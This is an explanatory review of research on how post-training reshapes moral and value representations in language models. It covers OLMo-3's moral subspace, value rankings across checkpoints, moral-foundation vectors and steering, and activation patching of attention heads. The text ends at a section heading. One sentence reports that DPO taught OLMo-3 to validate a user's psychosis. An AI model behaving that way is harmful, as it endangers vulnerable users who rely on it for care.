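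Reblitz-Richardson's only reference direction is for "persona", computed from texts in an assistant's voice and matched neutral texts, and the paper doesn't report the cosine between its base and SFT versions. About half of the persona direction's length lies in the moral subspace, so it isn't a clean control.

The persona direction had 0.510 of its length in the moral subspace in the base model and 0.506 in the Instruct model. If the persona direction had stayed fixed while the moral subspace rotated in an unrelated direction, that share would have fallen to about 0.39 (0.510 × 0.757). So the persona direction probably rotated too. Alternatively, SFT, which teaches a model to speak as an assistant, may have moved the moral directions towards the persona direction.

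Maruyama and Pace's results also suggest a general shift. For each of seven categories of harmful prompts, including violence, hate speech and financial crime, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean vector of harmless prompts from the category's mean vector. Across 39 checkpoints, all seven directions followed almost the same course, changing most between the base model and SFT and then staying in their new positions through DPO and the final Instruct model.

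The mean vector of the harmless prompts shifted at the same times as the others. This shift alone can't explain the turn, because moving both means by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. But it shows that training was changing the representation of ordinary text at those points.

As the harmfulness directions rotated during SFT, those for privacy violations and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction, so the rotation wasn't perfectly rigid. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single transformation of the whole space could account for most of the change.

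Harmfulness is too close to morality to serve as a neutral control, and SFT trains on it directly. According to *Olmo 3*, about 110,000 of the 2.15 million Instruct SFT prompts come from safety datasets. SFT also doesn't always rotate every direction. Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions changed little during Llama-3.1-8B's post-training.

A general shift that also moved the moral directions seems the more likely explanation, but the evidence is thin. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in base models for a matched set of non-moral concepts, which could serve as controls. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral ones. Tracking both sets through OLMo-3's SFT would show whether the moral directions rotated more than the non-moral ones.

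### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

OLMo-3 has no RLHF stage in the strict sense, so the small movement after SFT is weak evidence about RLHF. According to *Olmo 3*, the final stage trained the Instruct model on a mixture of general chat, maths and code. It followed the reasoning model's recipe, in which another language model judges the chat responses, so not all the rewards were checkable. Human preferences may have shaped the judge, but the developers did not fit a reward model to human choices for this stage. Nothing in the mixture seems designed to change moral judgments, so the stationary cosine can't show what RLHF on contested moral questions would do.

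DPO also used less data than SFT. The Instruct model was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs, compared with 2.15 million SFT prompts on top of the earlier reasoning data. DPO's loss also compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. The subspace may have stayed the same because the later stages changed the weights less, but neither Reblitz-Richardson nor Maruyama and Pace measured that.

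### How OLMo-3's expressed values changed

The model's answers did change during DPO. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, tested five OLMo-3-7B checkpoints: the base model, the SFT version of the reasoning model, and the Instruct model after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each of the test's 43,960 queries involves an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265 that includes "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity".

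For each answer, another language model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly it favoured each of the two values, using example responses as a guide. The value with the higher rating won the match. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning match results into scores:

P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The scores s rank the 265 values at each checkpoint. They are relative, so one value can drop because others have risen.

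The ranking of values changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during the reasoning model's SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. SFT raised values associated with safety, such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO then lowered them and raised others, such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". In one example, the model learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis.

The study attributes the small effect of reinforcement learning to the use of only checkable rewards. But *Olmo 3* describes using a language model as a judge, so this explanation is uncertain.

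Many of these shifts may reflect a single change in how often the model refuses. For some values, the response that favours the value most strongly is usually a refusal. For example, a model can show the greatest respect for "intellectual property rights" by declining to help someone copy protected work. The researchers calculated how often the strongest response for each value was a refusal, and this share correlated strongly with the value rankings of many commercial models. A model that refuses more will therefore seem to hold protective values more strongly.

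A second test used less dangerous queries and included no refusals among the example responses. Changes in value scores still correlated with the original refusal measure, though less strongly. Refusing may be only part of a broader tendency towards caution that affects many values together.

*Olmo 3* reports safety benchmark scores for the 7B Instruct model of 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. The score fell slightly in the last stage, even though expressed values changed least there. The values test may detect shifts in emphasis on everyday questions that a test of plainly harmful requests would miss.

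### When preference data move values

DPO doesn't always have such a large effect. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models themselves, so they could vary the data and the method separately. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. They measured drift as the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

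SFT changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. The shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support rose by 0.15. Each shift matched the leaning of its dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset is mainly intended to teach values.

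Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference methods: DPO; SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model; and PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. They used two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, which slightly understates it. On UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate. But on climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

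The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets took similar positions and differed mostly in style and length. To test whether this explained the small drift, the researchers generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because its objective penalizes departures from the SFT model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

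OLMo-3's DPO data may have been closer to these artificial pairs than to the standard datasets. For many pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For others, they used the worst available response as the rejected answer. They wanted a large difference in quality, but models that far apart in size may also differ in what they refuse and how cautiously they answer.

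DPO can make a model less safe even when the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives an example of this with a different dataset, whose preferred answers were much less safe than what OLMo-3 would have written by itself.

### Changed answers, unchanged directions

OLMo-3's DPO stage changed the ranking of expressed values but did not move the moral subspace. The two OLMo-3 studies seem to cover the same sequence of SFT, DPO and final Instruct models, though Reblitz-Richardson does not list the 25 checkpoints. Their results are compatible because the subspace separates moral texts from neutral ones, while the ranking concerns which values the model expresses. A model can refuse to help copy a film before DPO and agree afterwards, yet represent equally well at both stages that copying it raises a moral question.

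Refusals may account for much of the difference. The refusal direction in the Instruct model has little overlap with the moral subspace, so DPO could make refusals rarer without rotating any moral direction. The value scores would then change even if the model's representation of moral content did not.

DPO may also have changed how strongly existing representations affect the answer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* provides some evidence for this. The researchers computed a vector for each value from the SFT model's residual stream and measured how far the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones along it. Across the models they trained, these differences generally correlated positively with the changes in value scores, as one would expect if preference training strengthens or weakens distinctions the model already makes. But the researchers call their prediction results somewhat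 inconclusive, and a general shift in caution could explain much of the correlation.

The cosine would not detect several changes that matter, including a rescaling. Maruyama and Pace found only minor changes in the length of their harmfulness directions after early pretraining, which makes a large rescaling less likely, at least for harmfulness. Reblitz-Richardson measured the moral subspace at layer 16, on the tokens of the text being read, so DPO could have altered the later layers, or the activations at the tokens where the model starts its answer, without affecting that measurement.

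Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral foundation readings inside the model agreed with its answers 37.5% of the time after SFT, 47.9% after DPO and 50.0% in the final Instruct model. The largest increase came during DPO, while the subspace was stationary, which would fit a change in the readout. However, these percentages match 18, 23 and 24 out of 48, the number of scenarios in the paper's judgment test, so the increase during DPO may amount to only five scenarios. The correlation between the readings and the answers was also close to zero, at 0.02 after DPO and 0.05 in the final model.

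## Five moral foundations in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models

OLMo-3 is only one model family with one training recipe. Yu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from three developers: Meta's Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B, where B stands for billions of parameters), Mistral-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Qwen3-30B. They found all five moral foundations in every base model, though some only faintly. Post-training made some foundations stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and mostly made them stand out less in the Qwen models.

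Each pair includes only the base model and the final tuned model, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training caused a change. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, which covers 13 open models, reports that SFT reshapes a shared moral subspace but later preference learning does not, as in OLMo-3.

The base models matter because the first version of the paper, which Yu and colleagues submitted in January 2026, covered only two instruction-tuned models. It concluded that moral structure can emerge from the statistics of language alone, but results from models that had already gone through post-training could not establish this.

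### From vignettes to Reddit comments

The concept vectors come from one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to expand a published set of these vignettes to 1,325, with a little over 200 for each foundation and another 216 about social conventions rather than morals as a control group. Thirty-nine participants rated the behavior in the new vignettes about as wrong as that in the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale).

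At every layer of every model, the researchers took the difference of means between a foundation's scenes and the conventional ones. They then tested whether the resulting direction separates real comments. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection they used, which has 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums, each labelled by at least three trained annotators. The annotators split fairness into equality and proportionality. Earlier work such as *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) merges the two again to get five foundations.

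The corpus has no label for social conventions, so the comments that Yu and colleagues call "Social Norm" posts are presumably those that annotators marked as non-moral. If so, the vectors contrast moral breaches with breaches of convention, while the test contrasts moral comments with non-moral ones, and these two kinds of comment may also differ in topic, length and tone.

This test is hard because a direction learned from tidy sentences about wrongdoing is used to classify forum comments, which may praise as well as condemn. The labels are also noisy. Even the BERT classifiers that Trager and colleagues trained directly on the corpus reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of only 0.62 for care, 0.45 for loyalty and 0.40 for authority.

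Yu and colleagues kept only high-confidence comments with a single label. But they say the full corpus has 61,200 posts, which is close to the total number of annotations, about 61,000. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MFRC* lists the annotator and the confidence rating among the data fields, so the researchers may have counted each annotator's label as a separate post. In that case the same comment could appear several times, even in two groups. This repetition would affect the base and tuned models alike, but it would shrink the distances and make the sample look larger than it is.

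### How far apart the comments lie in base models

To compare two groups of comments by their scores along a foundation's vector, Yu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. With two groups of equal size, this amounts to sorting both, pairing the lowest with the lowest and so on, and averaging the gaps. In general,

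W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(q) − Q_B(q)| dq

where Q_A(q) is the score below which a fraction q of group A falls, and Q_B(q) is the same for group B. The lengths of internal vectors differ enormously between models, so the researchers divide by the pooled standard deviation within the groups:

W̃₁ = W₁ / σ_pooled, with σ_pooled² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations.

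For each model and foundation, the researchers used the layer with the largest distance, excluding layers where the moral comments scored lower than the other comments. All 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations showed significant separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest average distance (0.59) and the largest single distance (0.71, for sanctity). Across models, authority had the largest median distance (0.39) and loyalty the smallest (0.24).

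These distances are small. The table shows what they would mean if the scores formed two bell curves of equal width. The middle column is the AUC, the chance that a random moral comment scores higher than a random non-moral one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Standardized distance | Moral comment scores higher | Overlap of the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (weakest) | 55% | 94% |
| 0.24 (median, loyalty) | 57% | 90% |
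| 0.39 (median, authority) | 61% | 85% |
| 0.71 (strongest) | 69% | 72% |

The lowest AUC the paper reports, just above 0.55, is consistent with the first row. At that level, the direction is almost useless for classifying any single comment, although a large sample can still reveal an average difference.

Small Wasserstein distances are also hard to interpret, because the measure responds to differences in spread as well as in position. Two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.9 are 0.16 apart. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the gap between the means in pooled standard deviations. It exceeded 0.15 in every combination, so the moral comments do score higher on average.

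Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates the figures somewhat, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Only 598 comments in the corpus have loyalty as a majority label, and the standardized gap between a group of that size and a much larger one has a standard error of about 0.04. The evidence for pretrained moral structure is therefore solid in a model like Qwen2.5-7B but rather thin for the weakest combinations.

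One general direction for moral talk could produce all five separations without the model having five distinct foundations, so Yu and colleagues also measured the distances between foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, at most 0.27 apart, so the claim that the models separate morality into "irreducible" dimensions doesn't hold for that pair.

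Fairness lay closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, contrary to the usual grouping in Moral Foundations Theory. The two exceptions were the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so every tuned model matched its base. This is some of the best evidence that structure survives tuning. Part of the pattern may come from the comments, because all the models were given the same ones, but that wouldn't explain why both versions of the 32B model differ from the rest.

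### What changed after post-training

The main comparison holds the layer fixed. If L is the layer where the base model separates a foundation best, the change is

Δ = W̃₁(tuned, L) − W̃₁(base, L)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance for care rose by 0.35. That is about as large as the distance in a typical base model, so the paper's claim that post-training "does not introduce" moral structure understates the change in this model. The distance for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became harder to separate, and their distances fell by 0.09 to 0.34. No distance changed by more than 0.14 in Llama-3.1-70B, and the changes in the other Qwen models were small and mostly decreases.

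Using the same layer L for both models biases the comparison towards showing a fall in distance. The researchers chose L because the base model did well there, partly through luck, and the tuned model gets no such advantage. Even without noise, post-training might shift the best layer from, say, 20 to 17 without changing the distance at the best layer, and the comparison at layer 20 would still show a fall.

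The bias runs in only one direction, though. Provided the moral comments still score higher at layer L, the tuned model's best distance is at least as large as its distance there, so

best tuned distance − best base distance ≥ Δ

This objection therefore does not undermine the increases in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which would be at least as large if measured from peak to peak. The decreases are less certain, and some could disappear under that measurement.

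The appendix compares the peaks without giving numbers. The tuned Llama and Mistral models have higher peaks than their base models, while the peaks of the tuned Qwen2.5 models are "typically" lower or comparable. The comparable peaks suggest that part of the reported decline comes from the choice of layer.

A shift in the best layer probably doesn't explain the falls in Qwen2.5-7B. In both versions of that model, the distance for every foundation grows steadily through the network and peaks at the end. The two versions therefore have the same best layer, or nearly the same, and the two ways of comparing should nearly agree. Qwen2.5-14B and 32B are much less regular in their middle layers, so a shift could matter more there.

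A real fall in the last layers doesn't necessarily mean that tuning weakened the model's overall representation of morality. Those layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Yu and colleagues gave both versions only the raw text of each comment and read the vector at its last token. At that point, a base model predicts how a Reddit thread might continue, while a tuned model, trained on conversations with special markers around each message, may predict something quite different. Repeating the test with each comment in the model's chat format, and at an earlier layer, would show how much of the fall comes from the changed prediction.

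The direction of the changes doesn't depend much on the distance measure. It was the same in 34 of the 35 comparisons with Cohen's d, and in 30 with the AUC.

### Layers where the direction points the wrong way

The second measure is the direction-reversal rate. A layer counts as reversed for a foundation if the median score of that foundation's comments is lower than the median score of the comparison group. The rate is the share of reversed layers, averaged over the five foundations:

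reversal rate = (1/5) Σ_f (reversed layers for foundation f / all layers)

Post-training cut the reversal rate from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. The 8B model has 160 combinations of layer and foundation (32 layers × 5 foundations), of which about 53 were reversed before post-training and about 6 afterwards. The other model families changed much less. Qwen2.5-7B had no reversals in either version.

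Yu and colleagues interpret a reversal as a sign that the model encodes the foundation unstably or inverts it at that layer. A simpler interpretation is that the vector has failed to transfer from the vignettes to the comments. The vector is the difference between two means on the vignettes, and that difference always has a positive projection onto its own direction, so the average order can reverse only on the Reddit comments.

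This also connects the two measures. Let m be the difference between the mean vectors of a foundation's comments and the non-moral comments, and let φ be the angle between m and the vector from the vignettes. The standardized gap between the means is

d = ‖m‖ cos φ / σ_pooled

A layer where cos φ is negative will normally count as reversed. A vector unrelated to the comments would be reversed about half the time, so the 33% rate in the base 8B model indicates poor transfer. In that model, loyalty stayed near zero in the late layers, while fairness and sanctity had the wrong sign at the final peak. The main finding of 35 separable combinations excludes reversed layers, because the researchers searched for the best distance only among layers with the expected order.

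The drop in Llama is still large. After post-training, the contrast between a vignette about cruelty and one about bad manners is much more similar to the contrast between a moral comment and an ordinary one. The model may have come to represent moral content more consistently across styles of text. But neighbouring layers of the residual stream share most of their contents, so the roughly 47 combinations that changed sign are far from independent. Most of the drop could come from a few foundations changing sign over many consecutive layers.

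### How strongly a push changes the answers

To test whether the directions affect the answers, Yu and colleagues also steered the models. They gave each model items from a moral foundations questionnaire, added a foundation's vector at the end of the prompt, and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the five possible answers:

S = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

The size of the push is ρ, a fraction of the typical length of the residual-stream vector at that layer, and runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The slope k is the change in the rating per unit of ρ:

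S(ρ) − S(0) ≈ kρ

A slope of 1.42 therefore means that the largest push raises the rating by about 0.28 points (1.42 × 0.2). Post-training raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, the largest push changed the rating by 0.03 points before post-training and by about half a point afterward. In the four Qwen pairs, the slope fell by a factor of two to four.

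The response was close to a straight line in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, though the researchers had searched all the layers for the steepest upward line that fitted well. Each model therefore has its own steering layer, and a slope for the base model often comes from a different depth than the slope for its tuned version. The layers below are those that the researchers list in their check that steering did not damage general ability:

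| Pair | Layer, base | Layer, tuned | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 14 | 0.41 → 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 11 | 0.13 → 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 3 | fell two- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 15 | fell two- to fourfold |

Depth affects the slope because residual-stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer. The researchers choose the layer using a push of fixed absolute size, but they report the slope with the push measured relative to the typical vector length at that layer. If the same absolute push has the same effect at two layers, and vectors are four times as long at the later one, the slope is four times as high there. Moving from layer 18 to layer 3 could therefore produce much of the fall in Qwen2.5-7B on its own. The same effect would lower the slope in Mistral-7B, which makes the increase there more convincing. The Llama-3.1-8B figures don't have this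 problem because they compare the same layer.

The slope also depends on how sure the model is of its answer. Suppose a push adds t to the log-odds of each rating over the one below it. Then

dS/dt = variance of the rating under p₁, …, p₅

If a model gives all five ratings equal probability, the variance of its ratings is 2. If it puts 90% on one rating and 10% on the next, the variance is 0.09, so the same push changes its score only about 1/22 as much. Post-training that concentrated a Qwen model's probability on fewer questionnaire ratings would therefore lower its slope, even if the moral direction had the same effect on the log-odds.

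A further experiment suggests that this happens. Yu and colleagues steered along the difference between care and authority and measured the effect on two other questionnaires. They expected steering towards care to raise "universalism", or concern for all people and nature, and to lower a rating of political views on which higher scores are more conservative.

| Pair | Universalism, base → tuned | Conservatism, base → tuned |
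|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 → 0.354 | 0.156 → 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.014 → 0.165 | 0.189 → 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.060 → 0.207 | 0.085 → −0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.912 → 0.040 | −0.683 → 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.119 → 0.075 | −0.593 → 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.577 → −0.022 | −0.672 → 0.000 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.074 → 0.084 | 0.145 → 0.136 |

The effect on universalism rises in the Llama and Mistral pairs and falls in the three Qwen2.5 pairs, so the difference between developers isn't limited to the moral questionnaire. But the slopes in the conservatism column are zero to three decimals for all the tuned Qwen2.5 models. A model that always gives the same answer about its politics would produce that result. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak political results partly to post-training that suppresses political self-description.

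The slopes for Qwen3-30B deserve little weight. Its tuned version scored 26% on a standard four-option knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%, while the base version scored 76% in a related run. The method of reading answers from token probabilities evidently failed for the tuned model. The only two combinations that did not meet the researchers' standard for a linear response also came from the tuned model.

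In Mistral-7B, post-training seems to have made a moral direction influence the model's answers when it previously did not. The base model already separated moral from non-moral comments, but steering it along the same kind of direction hardly changed its answers. On the two additional questionnaires, all seven of the researchers' predictions held for the tuned model and none held for the base model. Another possible explanation is that the base model doesn't treat the questionnaire as something to answer, so nothing changes its ratings much. Steering both versions along an unrelated direction, such as formality, would help decide between these explanations. If the effect on ratings also rose twentyfold after tuning, the change would have little to do with morality.

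### Why "selective rewiring" goes further than the evidence

Yu and colleagues describe post-training as a "selective rewiring" of geometry that the model acquired in pretraining. "Selective" fits, since the effects differ by model and by foundation. They attribute these differences to each developer's training pipeline, but that explanation is less secure because the study covers only three developers, one of them with a single pair, and the two Llama models differ considerably from each other. The foundations also weakened most clearly where they had been strongest in the base model, so post-training may simply bring different base models closer to a common level.

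The study can't establish rewiring in the strict sense, because the researchers computed the vectors separately in each model, as with a refit probe. A foundation's vector could have rotated by 41 degrees, as the moral subspace did in OLMo-3, or by 90 degrees, without changing the distance.

The standardized gap can change for several reasons, given its formula. The moral and non-moral comments may have moved apart (a larger ‖m‖), the vignette direction may match the comments better (a smaller φ), or unrelated variation along the direction may have shrunk (a smaller σ_pooled). The first and third are forms of reweighting. The second involves some rotation of either the vignette contrast or the comment contrast, and the falling reversal rates make it likely in the Llama models. Even there, the rotation could be partial, and the same components could still produce the moral verdict. Comparing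 the attention heads that contribute to the verdict tests more directly whether the components are the same.

Yu and colleagues also analyzed the vectors with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features matched the fairness and loyalty vectors best in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and the care and sanctity vectors best in the tuned version, which the researchers take as a sign of rewiring. But they used a different autoencoder for each version. The one for the base model was trained on ordinary pretraining text, while the one for the tuned model was also trained on conversations and used a different rule for choosing the active features. Switching autoencoders could change the ranking even if the model had stayed the same.

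In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, pushing along the authority vector had less than a fifth of the effect of pushing along the care vector, yet pushing along the ten best-matching features changed the answers noticeably. Yu and colleagues infer that alignment hid the authority signal without erasing it. The contrast shows that a weak response to one vector doesn't prove that the signal was lost. But both results come from the tuned model, so they don't show that post-training caused the weak response.

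One could settle much of this by measuring the cosine between each foundation's base and tuned vectors, and the separation that the base vector achieves when applied unchanged to the tuned model. The experiments already produced both sets of vectors, and the code is public.

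## The attention heads behind a moral verdict, before and after instruction tuning

Liga and colleagues examined directly whether some parts of the network that produce a moral judgment still do so after tuning, which the distances that Yu and colleagues measured can't show. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they measured how much each attention head contributes to a moral verdict. The heads that contributed most were largely the same after tuning, although the total size of the contributions fell by nearly half in two of the smaller models. These heads aren't specific to morality, though, because they contribute just as much when the model judges bad manners or careless reasoning.

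### Copying the output of one head

An attention head moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens to the current token's residual stream. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads. Given "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", the model predicts the next word from the vector at "morally", which the word "Mocking" can affect only through attention heads.

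Liga and colleagues compare this prompt with "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". The two form a minimal pair: they differ as little as possible but should receive opposite verdicts. The verdict is a score S, the total probability of positive next words such as "right" and "acceptable" minus that of negative ones such as "wrong" and "bad".

To find the heads that produce the difference, the researchers used activation patching. The model first reads the "comforting" prompt, and the researchers save the output of every head. Then it reads the "mocking" prompt with one head's output replaced by the saved one. The effect of head h is the resulting change in the score:

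e_h = S(mocking, with the output of h copied from comforting) − S(mocking)

Suppose S is +0.5 for comforting and −0.5 for mocking. If copying one head's output raises the mocking score to −0.42, that head's effect is 0.08. The researchers repeat this for every head and every pair.

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If a head carries information about the crying child, patching it has no effect here, because both prompts mention the child. Copying a head's output from the better version into the worse one tests whether that head can move the verdict by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that this can miss a head that matters only in combination with another, because the other head still has its old output.

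### From raw effects to shares

Liga and colleagues began with 73 moral pairs, such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face, and 32 control pairs about things such as the weather in Paris in summer and winter. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had significantly larger raw effects on the moral pairs. But almost all heads had larger effects on these pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average, so the result doesn't show that 86% of the heads respond specifically to moral content.

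The factor dropped to 1.03 with 81 control pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence that also ended in "is morally". So moral content hadn't caused the difference. The original controls had a different ending and different answer words, and they didn't concern anyone's conduct.

To remove such differences in overall size, the researchers divide each head's effect by the sum over all heads:

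share_h = |e_h| / Σ_k |e_k|

If the absolute effects in the example add up to 2.0, the head with an effect of 0.08 has a share of 4%. (The sum can exceed the gap between the two scores because each effect is measured with all the other heads in place.) If tuning halves every effect, the head's effect falls to 0.04 and the sum to 1.0, but its share is still 4%. If tuning instead moves the head's effect to another head, the sum may stay at 2.0 while the shares change.

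Comparing each head's share of the total effect before and after tuning tests whether the verdict depends on the same heads, while the raw effects measure how far those heads move the score. A change in the shares would suggest rewiring. If the shares stayed constant while all the raw effects changed by the same factor, that would suggest reweighting, provided the score is a fair measure of influence.

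### What stayed the same after tuning

The average shares of all the heads in a model form its profile. Liga and colleagues correlated the profile of each base model with that of its tuned version, first on the original moral pairs and then on 80 new ones:

| Model | Profile correlation, original pairs | Profile correlation, new pairs | Rank of the base model's top head after tuning, original pairs | Change in summed raw effects, original pairs |
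|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 3 | −48% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 3 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 2 | −46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 6 | +13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 | −14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 | +20% |

The new pairs are the better test because the two versions in each pair have the same number of tokens. In about a third of the original pairs, the lengths differed, so patching copied some outputs to the wrong positions. The correlations on the new pairs are still high in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, where the correlation is 0.78. Noise doesn't explain that exception. Profiles from two halves of the same data correlate at 0.97 in the base model and 0.94 in the tuned one, and correcting for this raises the 0.78 only to about 0.82.

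In the base Llama-3.2-1B model, the profile for moral pairs correlated at 0.76 with the profile for non-moral judgments. Instruction tuning thus changed the moral profile less than switching to non-moral judgments did, although the non-moral pairs also differed more in wording.

Individual heads are less stable than the profile. The head with the largest difference in effect between moral and control pairs stayed first after tuning in three of the seven models. On the new pairs, its share of the effect ranked in the tuned model's top ten in only four models, though the researchers had predicted all seven. Its lowest rank was 74th, in Qwen2.5-7B. But that head is in the first layer, and its larger effect on moral pairs was not significant when measured as a share, so it may never have been important.

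The researchers also searched each model separately for the ten heads with the largest difference between moral and control pairs. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared eight of these heads, those of Qwen2.5-14B shared six, and those of Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller models shared two to five. Two random sets of ten from the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B would share about 0.2 heads on average.

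This is good evidence that tuning mostly keeps the same heads in use, but the profile can miss changes in what those heads do. The formula uses absolute values, so a head that pushed towards the better verdict before tuning and towards the worse one afterwards would keep its share. A head could also write its information along a rotated direction after tuning without changing its share. The ten selected heads contribute only about 2% of the final preference directly, so they must work mainly through later components, which the researchers did not compare between the base and tuned versions. *Decoded but Unused* compares the two versions of Gemma-3-4B to examine whether a distinction inside the network reaches the answer at all.

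### Why the smaller raw effects are hard to interpret

The apparent effect of tuning depends on the measure. When Liga and colleagues compared raw effects, the number of heads with significantly larger effects on moral than on control pairs fell by 32 to 95% after tuning in the models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but did not fall in the larger ones. When they compared shares instead, the number rose in five of the seven model pairs.

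The raw effects could shrink without any change in the heads, because S is a difference between probabilities. Let T be the total probability of the verdict words, and let p be the fraction of T that goes to the positive ones. Then

S = Tp − T(1 − p) = T(2p − 1)

If a head changes the log-odds of positive against negative words by a small amount δ and leaves T alone, the score changes by

ΔS ≈ 2T · p(1 − p) · δ

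With T = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the change is 0.40δ. If the tuned model puts half as much probability on verdict words (T = 0.4), because it is more likely to continue with a quotation mark or a longer phrase, the change from the same head falls to 0.20δ. A more decisive model also responds less, as it would on Yu and colleagues' questionnaire. With T back at 0.8 and p = 0.9, the change is 0.14δ. In either case, the effects of all heads on a pair shrink by roughly the same factor, so their shares stay about the same.

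Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component that adds 2 to a word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) may raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They generally prefer to measure the difference between two logits. The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject looked much more important when patches were scored by probability than by logit difference.

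Liga and colleagues report the change in raw effects between base and tuned models only on a probability score, so the simplest check is missing. But they also report that in Llama-3.2-1B, the effects on moral pairs went from 2.25 to 0.92 times those on control pairs. Since the moral effects fell by 48%, the control effects must have risen by roughly a quarter, so tuning evidently didn't weaken the heads in general. It could have moved probability away from the moral verdict words or weakened the heads' influence on those verdicts in particular.

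A removal experiment helps separate these possibilities. The researchers replaced the output of the ten selected heads at the last token with its average over all prompts, and measured what fraction of the preference for the better version disappeared. The fraction fell from 31% in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to 8% in the tuned one, and from 14% to slightly below zero in Llama-3.2-1B. A lower T, meaning less probability on verdict words, can't explain this drop by itself, because it shrinks the preference by the same factor before and after the removal and so cancels out of the fraction. A more decisive tuned model could explain it, as could the choice of heads, because the ten heads differ between the two versions.

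Qwen2.5-3B shows the opposite pattern. Its raw effects fell by 46%, but the fraction rose from about zero to 10%, so the lower score may well reflect a change in where the model puts its probability. In the two small Llama models, by contrast, the heads found in the tuned version probably do matter less to the verdict.

### The same heads judge manners and evidence

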